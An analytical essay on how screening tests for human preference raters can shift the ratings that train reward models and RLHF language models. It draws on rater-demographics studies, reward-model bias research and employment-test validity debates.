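Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, came close to testing what happens when a whole group of raters is missing. They used three separate pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

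Raters judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion, and whether it had any of four specific problems. The table shows the control pool's odds of seeing a problem divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to see it.

| Judgment | Control compared with LGBTQ | Control compared with African American |
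|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Attack on an identity | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19% toxic. The differences are statistically significant mainly because there were 382,500 ratings. The gap for threats is larger in relative terms, but the pools strongly disagreed about threats on fewer than 1% of comments.

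Larger disagreements about individual comments partly cancel out in the overall figures, because the control pool was stricter on some comments and more lenient on others. On about 12% of comments, the LGBTQ and African American pools' average scores each differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five people. If individual scores for a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five from the same pool would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time.

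Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned identity groups, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' averages were identical. The content of the most divisive comments also helps explain the disagreement. All five control raters but no African American raters called one sarcastic comment toxic. It suggested that a man who shot two police officers wouldn't be called a terrorist because he was white, and the control raters presumably took offence at that. The opposite happened with a comment that pointedly added that a killer was black and the victims were white. Four of the five control raters objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but no LGBTQ rater did.

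Goyal and colleagues then trained a toxicity detector on each pool's ratings and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the AUC was 0.79 for the LGBTQ pool's detector, 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On other comments from the news sites, the order was reversed, with AUCs of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively.

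No pool therefore produced the best detector overall. The result depends on whose labels the test uses, and other people with their own standards had labelled these test sets. The effect was clearest on particular comments. The control model scored a comment supporting gay marriage 0.52 for toxicity, while the LGBTQ model scored it 0.12. A website that hid everything above 0.5 would have hidden the comment only if it used the control model.

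### How a shared screener can hide differences

All three pools had passed the same 50-question screener, which required a score of at least 75%. The vendor then took the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues sensibly left out ambiguous questions about African Americans and LGBTQ people because they didn't want to dictate the answers. But whether a remark is an insult can also depend on a person's standards. Candidates who got a question wrong saw an explanation, which may have taught everyone the same standard.

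Suppose 80% of group X and 50% of group Y agree with the researchers about what counts as an insult, a gap of 30 points. A qualification test passes 90% of the people who agree and 30% of those who don't. Among those who pass, 92% of X and 75% of Y agree with the researchers, so the gap shrinks to 17 points. Comparing only the people who passed would underestimate how much the two groups differ.

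Screening can also make differences between groups easier to detect. People who click at random answer similarly regardless of their group, so removing them may widen the measured gap. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need ratings from some of the candidates who failed.

### Most variation is within groups

Attempts to predict individuals' ratings from their demographics have mostly done badly. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans to predict each person's ratings, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The predictions didn't significantly improve, and randomly assigned groups worked just as well. But the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so demographics may have had little to add.

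Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a harder test, using raters who were not in the model's training data. They combined five datasets with 2,614 raters in total, including DICES-350 and POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model a new rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions over the text alone. These details did help with raters in the training data, but mainly with those whose combination of traits was unique, so the model had apparently learned to identify individuals rather than how their groups tend to rate.

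In the same POPQUORN data, Black and White raters differ significantly, yet race and other traits barely help predict how a new rater will respond. A few unusual raters may account for part of the gap, but even a real gap would be compatible with such weak prediction.

Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, score a reply for harm, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If B's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than A's, group membership explains only about 2% of the variation in scores. A randomly chosen person from B will be stricter than a randomly chosen person from A only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average.

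Yet if 50% of A would call the reply harmful, 62% of B would. Individual differences largely average out in a big pool, but the 12-point gap between the groups doesn't. If a screen with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 cut B's share of the pool from 50% to 40%, the percentage of all raters who called the reply harmful would fall by 1.2 points. Excluding B entirely would lower it by six points.

The prediction studies suggest that losing a group of raters will often change the ratings only slightly, but they don't prove that the ratings would stay the same. They also suggest that grouping raters by opinion may be more informative. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, clusters of like-minded raters improved predictions across 40 datasets in 18 languages.

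However, all the raters in both Orlikowski studies were American, and neither study looked at religion, politics or nationality. Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to help more in predicting ratings when the comments are about the raters' own groups, as in Goyal's experiment. They also cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and two co-authors in which demographics did improve predictions of individual ratings.

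### Which tasks divide people most

On factual questions, groups may differ in accuracy, but the correct answer is the same for everyone. In POPQUORN's reading test, which scored answers from 0 to 1, Black raters scored 0.03 lower than White raters after allowing for other traits, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest adults. The researchers note that the racial gaps mirror known inequalities in American education. Excluding a lower-scoring group may be unfair to its members, but the main effect on the model is to remove some mistakes, many of which the developer could also catch by comparing several raters' answers.

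Differences over writing quality seem modest. In a survey for *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people compared possible morals for stories from their own and other cultures. Culture influenced which morals they preferred, but less than whether the moral suited the story. They also preferred AI-written morals to human ones whatever the culture. Raters may differ more over tone. In POPQUORN, Black raters found the same Reddit comments more offensive than other raters did but the same emails more polite, so they weren't simply harsher judges.

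Groups disagree most about what is offensive when the material concerns a group's own experience. Homan and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which raters' backgrounds and attitudes were more closely related to their judgments of anti-Black posts than to their judgments of vulgar ones. Ordinary conversations may give raters little to disagree about. When Petrova and colleagues asked people which chatbot did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties.

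Politics and religion probably produce the largest differences, though there is less direct evidence about AI answers. Political affiliation had only a modest effect in the Prolific study, perhaps because people chose their own topics and many had no reason to discuss politics. Goyal and colleagues examined the 100 comments with large disagreements between pools and found that many were political.

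Religious differences may also be missing from preference data because the models' answers are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. But when the researchers had 21 models each write four answers to everyday requests, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. If none of the four answers mentions faith, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one, and the preference data will look much the same however many religious people the screen excluded.

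## How does a filtered rater pool change the trained model?

Filtering out part of a group of raters changes a model noticeably only when their opinions would have affected which answer won. That is most likely when raters are almost evenly divided, because a small change in the pool can then reverse the result.

### When a screen reverses the result

Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to compare two answers, X and Y. If 40% of group A and 75% of group B prefer X, then X narrowly wins, with 155 of the 300 applicants (51.7%) preferring it.

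The applicants then take a test that 120 people from A and 40 from B pass, as in the earlier example with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. If their opinion of X doesn't affect whether they pass, 48 of the 120 and 30 of the 40 prefer it. X now has 78 supporters out of 160, or 48.75%, so Y wins.

The earlier formula, change in share times difference between groups, gives this drop:

(0.25 − 0.333) × (0.75 − 0.40) ≈ −0.029

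A reward model that fitted all 300 choices exactly would score X 0.07 above Y, which is ln(155/145). One that exactly fitted only the 160 choices made by raters who passed would score X 0.05 below Y, which is ln(82/78).

X keeps its lead as long as B provides more than 28.6% of the ratings. With these numbers of applicants, B's share drops below that level once the adverse impact ratio falls below 0.8, which happens to be the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The match is a coincidence. The ratio at which X loses its lead depends on how much of B prefers X, so no single ratio is safe for every question. If 80% of B preferred X, the ratio could fall to 0.67 before X lost its lead, but if 72% did, a ratio of 0.9 would be enough to reverse the result.

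On most questions, the same test would not change which answer the majority prefers. If 60% of A and 65% of B prefer X, the test lowers support for X from 61.7% to 61.25% and the gap in reward from 0.48 to 0.46. Even if the groups differed by 35 points, the majority would switch only on questions where X started with between 50% and 52.9% support. A developer could therefore find that a screen hardly affects ordinary requests but changes the model's answers to a few contested ones.

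Chance can easily outweigh a shift of this size. If a developer hires 40 raters at random, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, the share who prefer X will typically differ from the share among applicants by about eight points. These chance differences average out over many rounds of hiring, but the test's effect does not.

Real reward models are also usually trained on only one vote per pair of answers, so they can't learn the majority preference from any single pair. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, according to Ouyang and colleagues. The reward model has to learn a slight preference, such as for blunt answers over gentle ones, from thousands of different pairs. So the shift from 51.7% to 48.75% matters most when X and Y are two styles that recur across many pairs.

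### How training can magnify a small shift

A language model trained with RLHF doesn't simply copy the raters' percentages. Suppose the last step of training reaches the best possible balance between a high reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, then

odds of X after training = odds of X before training × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives X 51.7% of the time if it learns from all the applicants and 48.75% if it learns only from those who passed, the same percentages as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the figures are 66% and 38%, and with β at 0.02, they are 97% and 8%. A three-point change among the raters can therefore reverse the answer most users see.

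In the example with a small gap in preference, the model still gives X about 99% of the time when β is 0.1, whether or not the developer screens the raters. Direct preference optimization is designed to reach the same balance, so the formula also applies to it.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the best balance, and reward models make errors much larger than a gap of 0.07. OpenAI's reward models predicted only 72.4% of the choices made by the raters who supplied their training data. On a question this close, a reward model might well favour the wrong answer even without any screen. The screen's effect is more plausible for a style that appears in thousands of comparisons, where individual errors partly cancel out.

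Raters can also influence the model before this step, because some of them write the example answers it first learns to imitate. According to Chalkidis, Meta tested the people who wrote examples for Llama 2 on grammar, reading and writing, and on how well they matched its guidelines for sensitive topics. If such a test turned away people who write gently, the model would be blunter even before anyone compared two answers.

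### When the test favours an opinion within a group

So far, the people who passed had the same tastes as the rest of their group. Now suppose X is the gentle answer, Y is the blunt one, and the researchers who wrote the answer key like blunt answers. In group B, 24 of the 75 people who prefer X pass, and 16 of the 25 who prefer Y. The total is still 40, so B's pass rate and the adverse impact ratio don't change. But only 60% of B's raters now prefer X, compared with 75% of B's applicants.

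The table compares several versions of the test. In all of them, 40% of A's raters prefer X.

| Who rates | B's share of ratings | B's support for X | Overall support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 33.3% | 75% | 51.7% |
| Those who pass a test unrelated to opinion | 25% | 75% | 48.75% |
| Those who pass a test that favours Y within B | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| The same people, weighted to restore B's share | 33.3% | 60% | 46.7% |
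| Those who pass a test that favours Y within B but passes both groups at 60% | 33.3% | 65% | 48.3% |

In the third row, X has lost 6.7 points. Having fewer raters from B accounts for 2.9 of those points. The change of opinion among B's raters accounts for the other 3.75 (B's new share of 25% multiplied by the 15-point drop in its support).

Weighting raters by group fixes only the first part. Each rater from B counts as 1.33 people and each from A as 0.89, which restores B's original share. But this gives extra weight to 40 people who no longer represent B, so support for X recovers only to 46.7%. To get back to 51.7%, the developer would have to weight each rater by 1 divided by the pass rate of people with the same group and opinion. Each rater from A would count as 1.67 people (1/0.6), each of B's remaining supporters of X as 3.13 (1/0.32) and each of B's supporters of Y as 1.56 (1/0.64).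 A developer can't know these pass rates unless it has asked the people who failed what they think.

A test that penalizes an opinion in every group can skew preferences far more than one that penalizes it in only one group, yet look fairer. If 32% of raters who prefer X and 64% of those who prefer Y pass in both A and B, X's support falls to about 35%. But the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.78, because A's pass rate drops to 51%.

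This kind of selection is plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency filter changed about 11% of harm verdicts, although they found little evidence that raters' demographics predicted who failed it.

Whether the lost support for X is an error depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. Coyne argues that if raters only extend the designers' judgment, worries about representation are misplaced and we should expect the pool to resemble the designers. In one of the other roles, the test has discarded evidence, and in the other it has denied part of the public a say. Coyne also distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which has them in roughly the right proportions. A pool that is 25% B is still diverse, but the eight percentage points B lost were enough to reverse the result.

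### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Experiments can show whether differences between raters carry over to models trained on their ratings. In Goyal and colleagues' study, toxicity detectors trained on ratings from different pools scored some comments very differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with language models that write answers.

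In one study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each read five answers to prompts about gender, such as a request to explain why women are annoying. They rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping. An AI model without safety training wrote the answers, so some were offensive.

Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, and Black and conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. The paper describes men's ratings as 18% less toxic, but the 2025 extended version shows that this is an odds ratio of 0.82. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26% of men would. The difference between Black and White participants on emotional awareness was larger, with an odds ratio of 1.44. If 40% of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black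 participants would. The two countries didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of seven small models on different groups' ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in the trained models' scores |
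|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer as either emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 0.046 means about five more answers per 100 counted as aware. The effects didn't spread to other behaviour. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness.

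This is good evidence that differences between raters can affect a trained model, but the table doesn't show which group's ratings produced the better model. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. These participants may have recognized awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini rated as cold. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time, but a panel of Black readers might have ranked the models differently.

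The study also compared extreme cases, since each model learned from only one group, whereas a screen usually changes the mix of raters by a few percentage points. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, cutting Black raters from 33% to 25% of a pool that is otherwise White would change the emotional-awareness score by about 0.004, or fewer than one answer in 200. Excluding them completely would change it by 0.015. This assumption is rough, because training can magnify small shifts on close questions. Still, given these figures, a moderately unequal pass rate is unlikely to transform a model's general manner.

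A commercial model might change less than these seven did, because they were all "uncensored" versions that would readily produce offensive text and so had a lot of room for improvement. Some groups of participants were also small. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

### Design choices had larger effects

How the researchers used the ratings mattered more than which group gave them. They trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, tried five ways of handling disagreement between raters, and measured how far each model's toxicity fell from its level before this training.

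| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers that raters agreed on unanimously | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by an extra 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training.

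That conclusion needs some care because the methods left different amounts of training data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the training set. A model trained on so little data might improve less even if the disagreement were only noise. But the amount of data doesn't explain all of the difference, because averaging did much better than majority voting even though both produce one label per answer.

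The rating scale and the training algorithm also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. When they trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization cut it by only 0.020.

These choices mostly affect how strongly a model learns from its raters, so they could strengthen or weaken the effect of a skewed pool. Two developers could use the same screen and raters and end up with different amounts of bias.

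Ali and colleagues also screened their own participants. They required an approval rate above 95% on Prolific and excluded people who failed both attention checks, finished in under five minutes or gave the same rating for all five qualities. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the people they recruited. They don't report the excluded people's demographics or train a model on their ratings, so the experiment compares groups of people who passed and has no unscreened pool.

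### OpenAI's unscreened raters

OpenAI came closer to that comparison with InstructGPT when it hired a second group of raters without testing them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did.

When Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3, their raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. With a gap that wide, differences in the raters' taste could have had little effect on the result. To detect such differences, OpenAI would have had to compare two competent answers that differed in tone.

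The unscreened raters also agreed with each other nearly five percentage points more often than the screened raters did. If the test had selected people with similar opinions, we would expect the opposite. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the unscreened raters produced no training data and may have judged easier comparisons, so the figures are only weak evidence that the test didn't narrow the range of opinions.

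In another experiment, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The small drop suggests that the models weren't just learning the quirks of individual raters. However, everyone in the five groups had apparently passed the screening test, so the experiment measured how well a reward model predicts the choices of other screened raters. Testing the models on people who had failed would have been more informative.

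The biggest limitation is that the screened and unscreened raters come from the same vendors, which have already filtered both. Suppose group B makes up a third of the people who want the work, but a vendor's country and work-history rules cut its share to 10%. OpenAI's test, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, then cuts that share to 7%. If support for X is 35 points higher in group B than among other raters, the vendor's rules lower overall support for X by about eight points and the test lowers it by about one. Comparing screened and unscreened raters from that vendor could detect only the one-point drop caused by the test.

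Ouyang and colleagues also give an example of how instructions to raters can shape a model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, or acknowledging uncertainty. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model listed unpredictable factors such as the density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. A more representative pool with the same instructions might have taught the model the same habit.

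### Biases in finished reward models

Researchers have also examined trained reward models, and some of the biases they found are what we might expect from a narrow rater pool.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers used a set of rules to translate prompts, along with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, into the dialect. They then checked whether the models still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

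One prompt was a question about where to have a sick dog put down. A reward model favoured an answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet when the prompt was in mainstream English, but a flat refusal to help when it was in the dialect. A language model trained on such rewards might learn to give worse answers to people who write in the dialect.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream text than to rule-based translations of it into dialect. But on pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translations may have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test because they came mostly from social media and had no prompts.

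When a prompt was in African American Language, the reward models still favoured replies in mainstream English. A more representative rater pool might not change this. In a 2025 study the researchers cite, speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked at more groups in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They used people's scores for AI answers in PRISM to measure how often each of nine reward models matched those people's choices about which of two answers was better. For each trait, they then compared the groups whose choices the model matched most and least often.

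| Trait | Gap in agreement, lowest to highest across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |

The large gap in the religion figures is between the two most extreme of many groups, some of them small. Even if a reward model matched everyone equally well, chance would usually produce a larger gap between the most extreme of ten groups than between only two groups. Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, some groups may have asked about more divisive topics. Any model would also match less consistent raters less well.

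The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and scored the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher on average than those for any religious group, and non-binary answers scored lower than men's or women's. This is weaker evidence about the groups themselves, because GPT-4o may have imitated stereotypes.

### Why these biases don't identify screening as the cause

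Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that uneven rater pools explain much of the pattern, but they didn't test this. *Rejected Dialects* says the scarcity of African American Language in preference data may partly explain the lower accuracy, and also mentions racial biases from the model's original training on web text. Neither study had data on who failed a screening test.

Two of the nine reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, share a base model but were trained on different preference data. The gap by religion was 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7B, and the gap by location was 8.1 and 5.1. This suggests that preference data affect these gaps, not just the earlier training. But two datasets can differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as their raters.

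Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models not trained on feedback tended to reflect the views of Americans with lower incomes and moderate politics. After that training, models tended to reflect the views of liberal, educated and well-paid Americans. This change is hard to explain by web text alone, and nearly 90% of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey had degrees.

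A rater pool can be highly educated without a demanding test. For an early Anthropic project, researchers chose the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers and deliberately didn't filter them by agreement or other direct measures of quality. More than 70% of those raters had degrees. Recruitment, instructions and company policy could all have pushed models in the same direction without a qualification test.

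Some preference data come from people who never took a rater qualification test. Anthropic and Meta both trained early reward models partly on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The sites' users may be unrepresentative, but no developer screened them.

Developers can also change a reward model's biases after collecting the ratings. Li, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to give similar scores to answers from different groups. This reduced its average gap in agreement from 5.9 to 3.4 points, but its score on a standard test of chat answers fell from 94.4 to 88.8. Two models with equally narrow rater pools could therefore show different biases, so a reward model's bias doesn't reliably show how its developer chose raters.

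None of these studies isolated the effect of a screen. To do that, a developer would need everyone who attempted the screen, including those who failed, to rate the same answers. It could then train one model on all the ratings and another on only the ratings from people who passed, keeping everything else the same.

### Do human raters still matter enough?

One could object that qualification tests are becoming irrelevant because raters now do less of the training, and this is largely true.

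In Chalkidis's survey, early projects collected roughly 50,000 to 200,000 human comparisons, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. By Llama 3, Meta reported that most of its training data came from models. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and had AI systems use it to produce and judge answers. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. Users' prompts also help determine what a model is trained on.

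The simplest way to include these other sources is as a weighted average. If human raters provide a fraction h of the feedback on some question, then

overall support for X = h × raters' support + (1 − h) × support from other sources

If human raters provide 20% of the feedback (h = 20%), the 2.9-point drop among them becomes a drop of less than 0.6 points overall. If the other sources favour X 55% of the time, X keeps its lead unless human raters provide at least 80% of the feedback. But if the other sources are evenly divided, even a small share of human ratings determines which answer is preferred overall.

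The right value of h also varies by topic. Human ratings could be 5% of a developer's training data but half of what it uses to teach tone, because much of the rest concerns mathematics and code. A screen that changes the mix of opinions about tone among raters would then have far more influence than one would expect from the 5% figure.

AI feedback may also reflect the raters' preferences. In their project on 47 language varieties, Whitehouse and colleagues trained AI judges on human scores, then used one of the judges to help train another model. If a judge is trained on scores from a filtered pool that prefers blunt answers, it can apply that preference in millions of comparisons that no person sees. The human share of the feedback would look tiny, even though most of the feedback came indirectly from the same few raters.

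Written principles can break this connection. If a developer's principles call for gentle answers, an AI judge may favour X whatever the raters thought. Anthropic presented its constitution as a way to state values explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in human feedback. This gives more influence to the people who write the principles. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults contributed to a constitution. The resulting model was less socially biased in many respects than one trained on Anthropic's own version, and more willing to engage with contentious topics. Any rule about who may contribute to such a document would raise the same questions as a rater screen.

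Developers still use human raters to some extent. Anthropic stated that workers selected preferred outputs to train Claude 3, evaluated answers and looked for safety weaknesses, and it said something similar about Claude 4 in May 2025. But in most of the latest documents in Chalkidis's survey, which ends in August 2025, companies don't explain whether or how they use human feedback. The human share may have fallen further since then.

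The objection is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the rater's taste. It is weaker for tone, offensiveness and political balance, where software can't check the answer and an AI judge needs to be given a standard. These are also the subjects on which a screen is most likely to treat disagreement as carelessness.

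## How can a screen protect quality without narrowing the pool?

A screen will narrow the pool less if it tests only what the job requires and removes people only on strong evidence of carelessness. Employers' methods for justifying a test are a good place to start.

### How employers justify a test

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing content validity, meaning the test is a fair sample of the job. A typing test for typists is the classic example. A rater screen has content validity if applicants do a few ordinary rating tasks like those they would later be paid to do. But the Guidelines don't accept this defence for tests of mental traits such as intelligence, common sense or judgment. A developer who says a labelling test measures "good judgment" would need other evidence that the test is valid.

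The main alternative is criterion validity. The employer measures how well people do the job (the criterion) and checks whether those with higher test scores do it better. Researchers report the result as a correlation, where 0 means test scores don't predict job performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

The employer should also look for alternatives. If two tests serve the purpose about equally well, the Guidelines favour the one with less adverse impact, for example a short English test over a list of permitted countries.

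A screening test that fairly samples the job also needs a sound answer key, and researchers aren't always the best people to write it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that labelled Twitter images to detect risks of violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. People with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from social-work graduate students who had trained for the task. A screening test written by the students might have excluded the people who understood the images best.

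### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Tests of general mental ability seemed to be among the best predictors of performance, but they also had the largest score gap between Black and White applicants, so employers long believed they had to choose between accurate tests and a diverse workforce. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that researchers had considerably overestimated how well selection methods work. A year later, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the consequences for employers.

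The first three columns of figures below come from their comparison. The last shows what the adverse impact ratio would be if half of White applicants passed and scores followed a bell curve.

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Black–White gap in standard deviations | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
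| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The dispute is mostly about a correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the people left to study have similar scores, so the test looks less predictive than it was among applicants. The standard correction is

corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

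Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and employees' scores are 70% as spread out as applicants', U is 1.43 and the corrected validity is 0.35.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to how earlier researchers applied it. About 80% of the studies tested current employees whom the employer had hired by some other method, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier researchers still gave these studies the large correction that suits studies of people hired on the test itself.

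Under the old estimates, dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods cut their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new ones, it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. Berry, Lievens and colleagues likewise found, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, that leaving out ability tests has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. However, employers still have to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.80.

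Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute this in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, which identifies conditions in which range restriction matters even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues reply that the effect is large only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test under study, and they doubt that this was typical. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) traced some of the overestimation to a different cause, the use of national norms instead of recent data on local applicants. Oh and five other researchers defended ability tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

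I find the case for lower estimates fairly convincing, but developers can learn from the debate without settling it. A test should improve predictions of performance beyond what the other tests in use already provide. A developer that already uses factual gold questions should ask how many more careless people an agreement test would catch, and whom else it would exclude.

Range restriction also affects anyone who studies raters. Even if Meta's ten-question test were excellent, the 29 people who passed had scores too similar to predict which of them would do the best work.

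### What counts as good rating?

For factual tasks, the criterion is accuracy. For value judgments, the obvious criterion is agreement with the researchers, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose everyone in an applicant pool is equally careful, but half share the researchers' taste and match their answers 90% of the time, while the other half match 60%. The screen has ten questions of taste, and the developer later measures "quality" as agreement with the researchers on 100 more. The two scores would correlate at about 0.73, far higher than for any hiring method in the table. The screen would look like an excellent test of quality, although it measured only taste.

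Ordinary jobs also have this problem because the criterion is often a manager's opinion, but it is milder because managers can usually point to actual mistakes as well. Managers' opinions aren't very consistent, either. Sackett and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.61 for ratings of non-managers and 0.46 for ratings of managers.

One exception is a rater whose job is to report what other people think. If the question is whether most Catholics would find a joke offensive, the developer can survey Catholics and check the rater's answer against the result. This check tests knowledge of Catholics' opinions, so a rater who loves the joke could still pass.

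Many developers don't seem to validate their screens even where they could. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who commissioned data work for AI systems, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One required 50 completed tasks, another 100 and another 1,000. Minimum approval rates ranged from above 95% to 99%. One person wanted raters from the general public and hoped to avoid bias towards fluent English speakers, but still filtered by past approval rate. A few had some evidence for their choices. One of them compared costs and found that paying extra for Masters workers saved money. Rothschild and colleagues argue that these screens fail basic standards for measurement. That criticism seems generally fair, although the interviewees weren't a representative sample.

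### When is a strict screen worth it?

Screens are usually strict in order to keep out spam. *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset that Meta researchers introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used a good test item for this purpose. A user asks for an essay for a school science project, and only one of the four answers is an essay. The others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. People of any religion or political party should choose the essay, so a developer can be strict with raters who repeatedly fail items like this.

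However, random clicks weaken preferences without reversing them, except by chance in small samples, because they pull results towards 50%. If 70% of careful raters prefer answer X and 15% of the pool click at random, X still wins, but its support falls to 67% and the best-fitting reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.71.

Lazy habits do more harm. If 15% of raters always choose the longer answer and 48% of the careful ones prefer it, the longer answer gets 56% of the votes, and the reward model learns to favor long answers. Strict screening is therefore most useful against raters with habits like this. A developer can catch them with attention checks in which the longer answer is plainly wrong.

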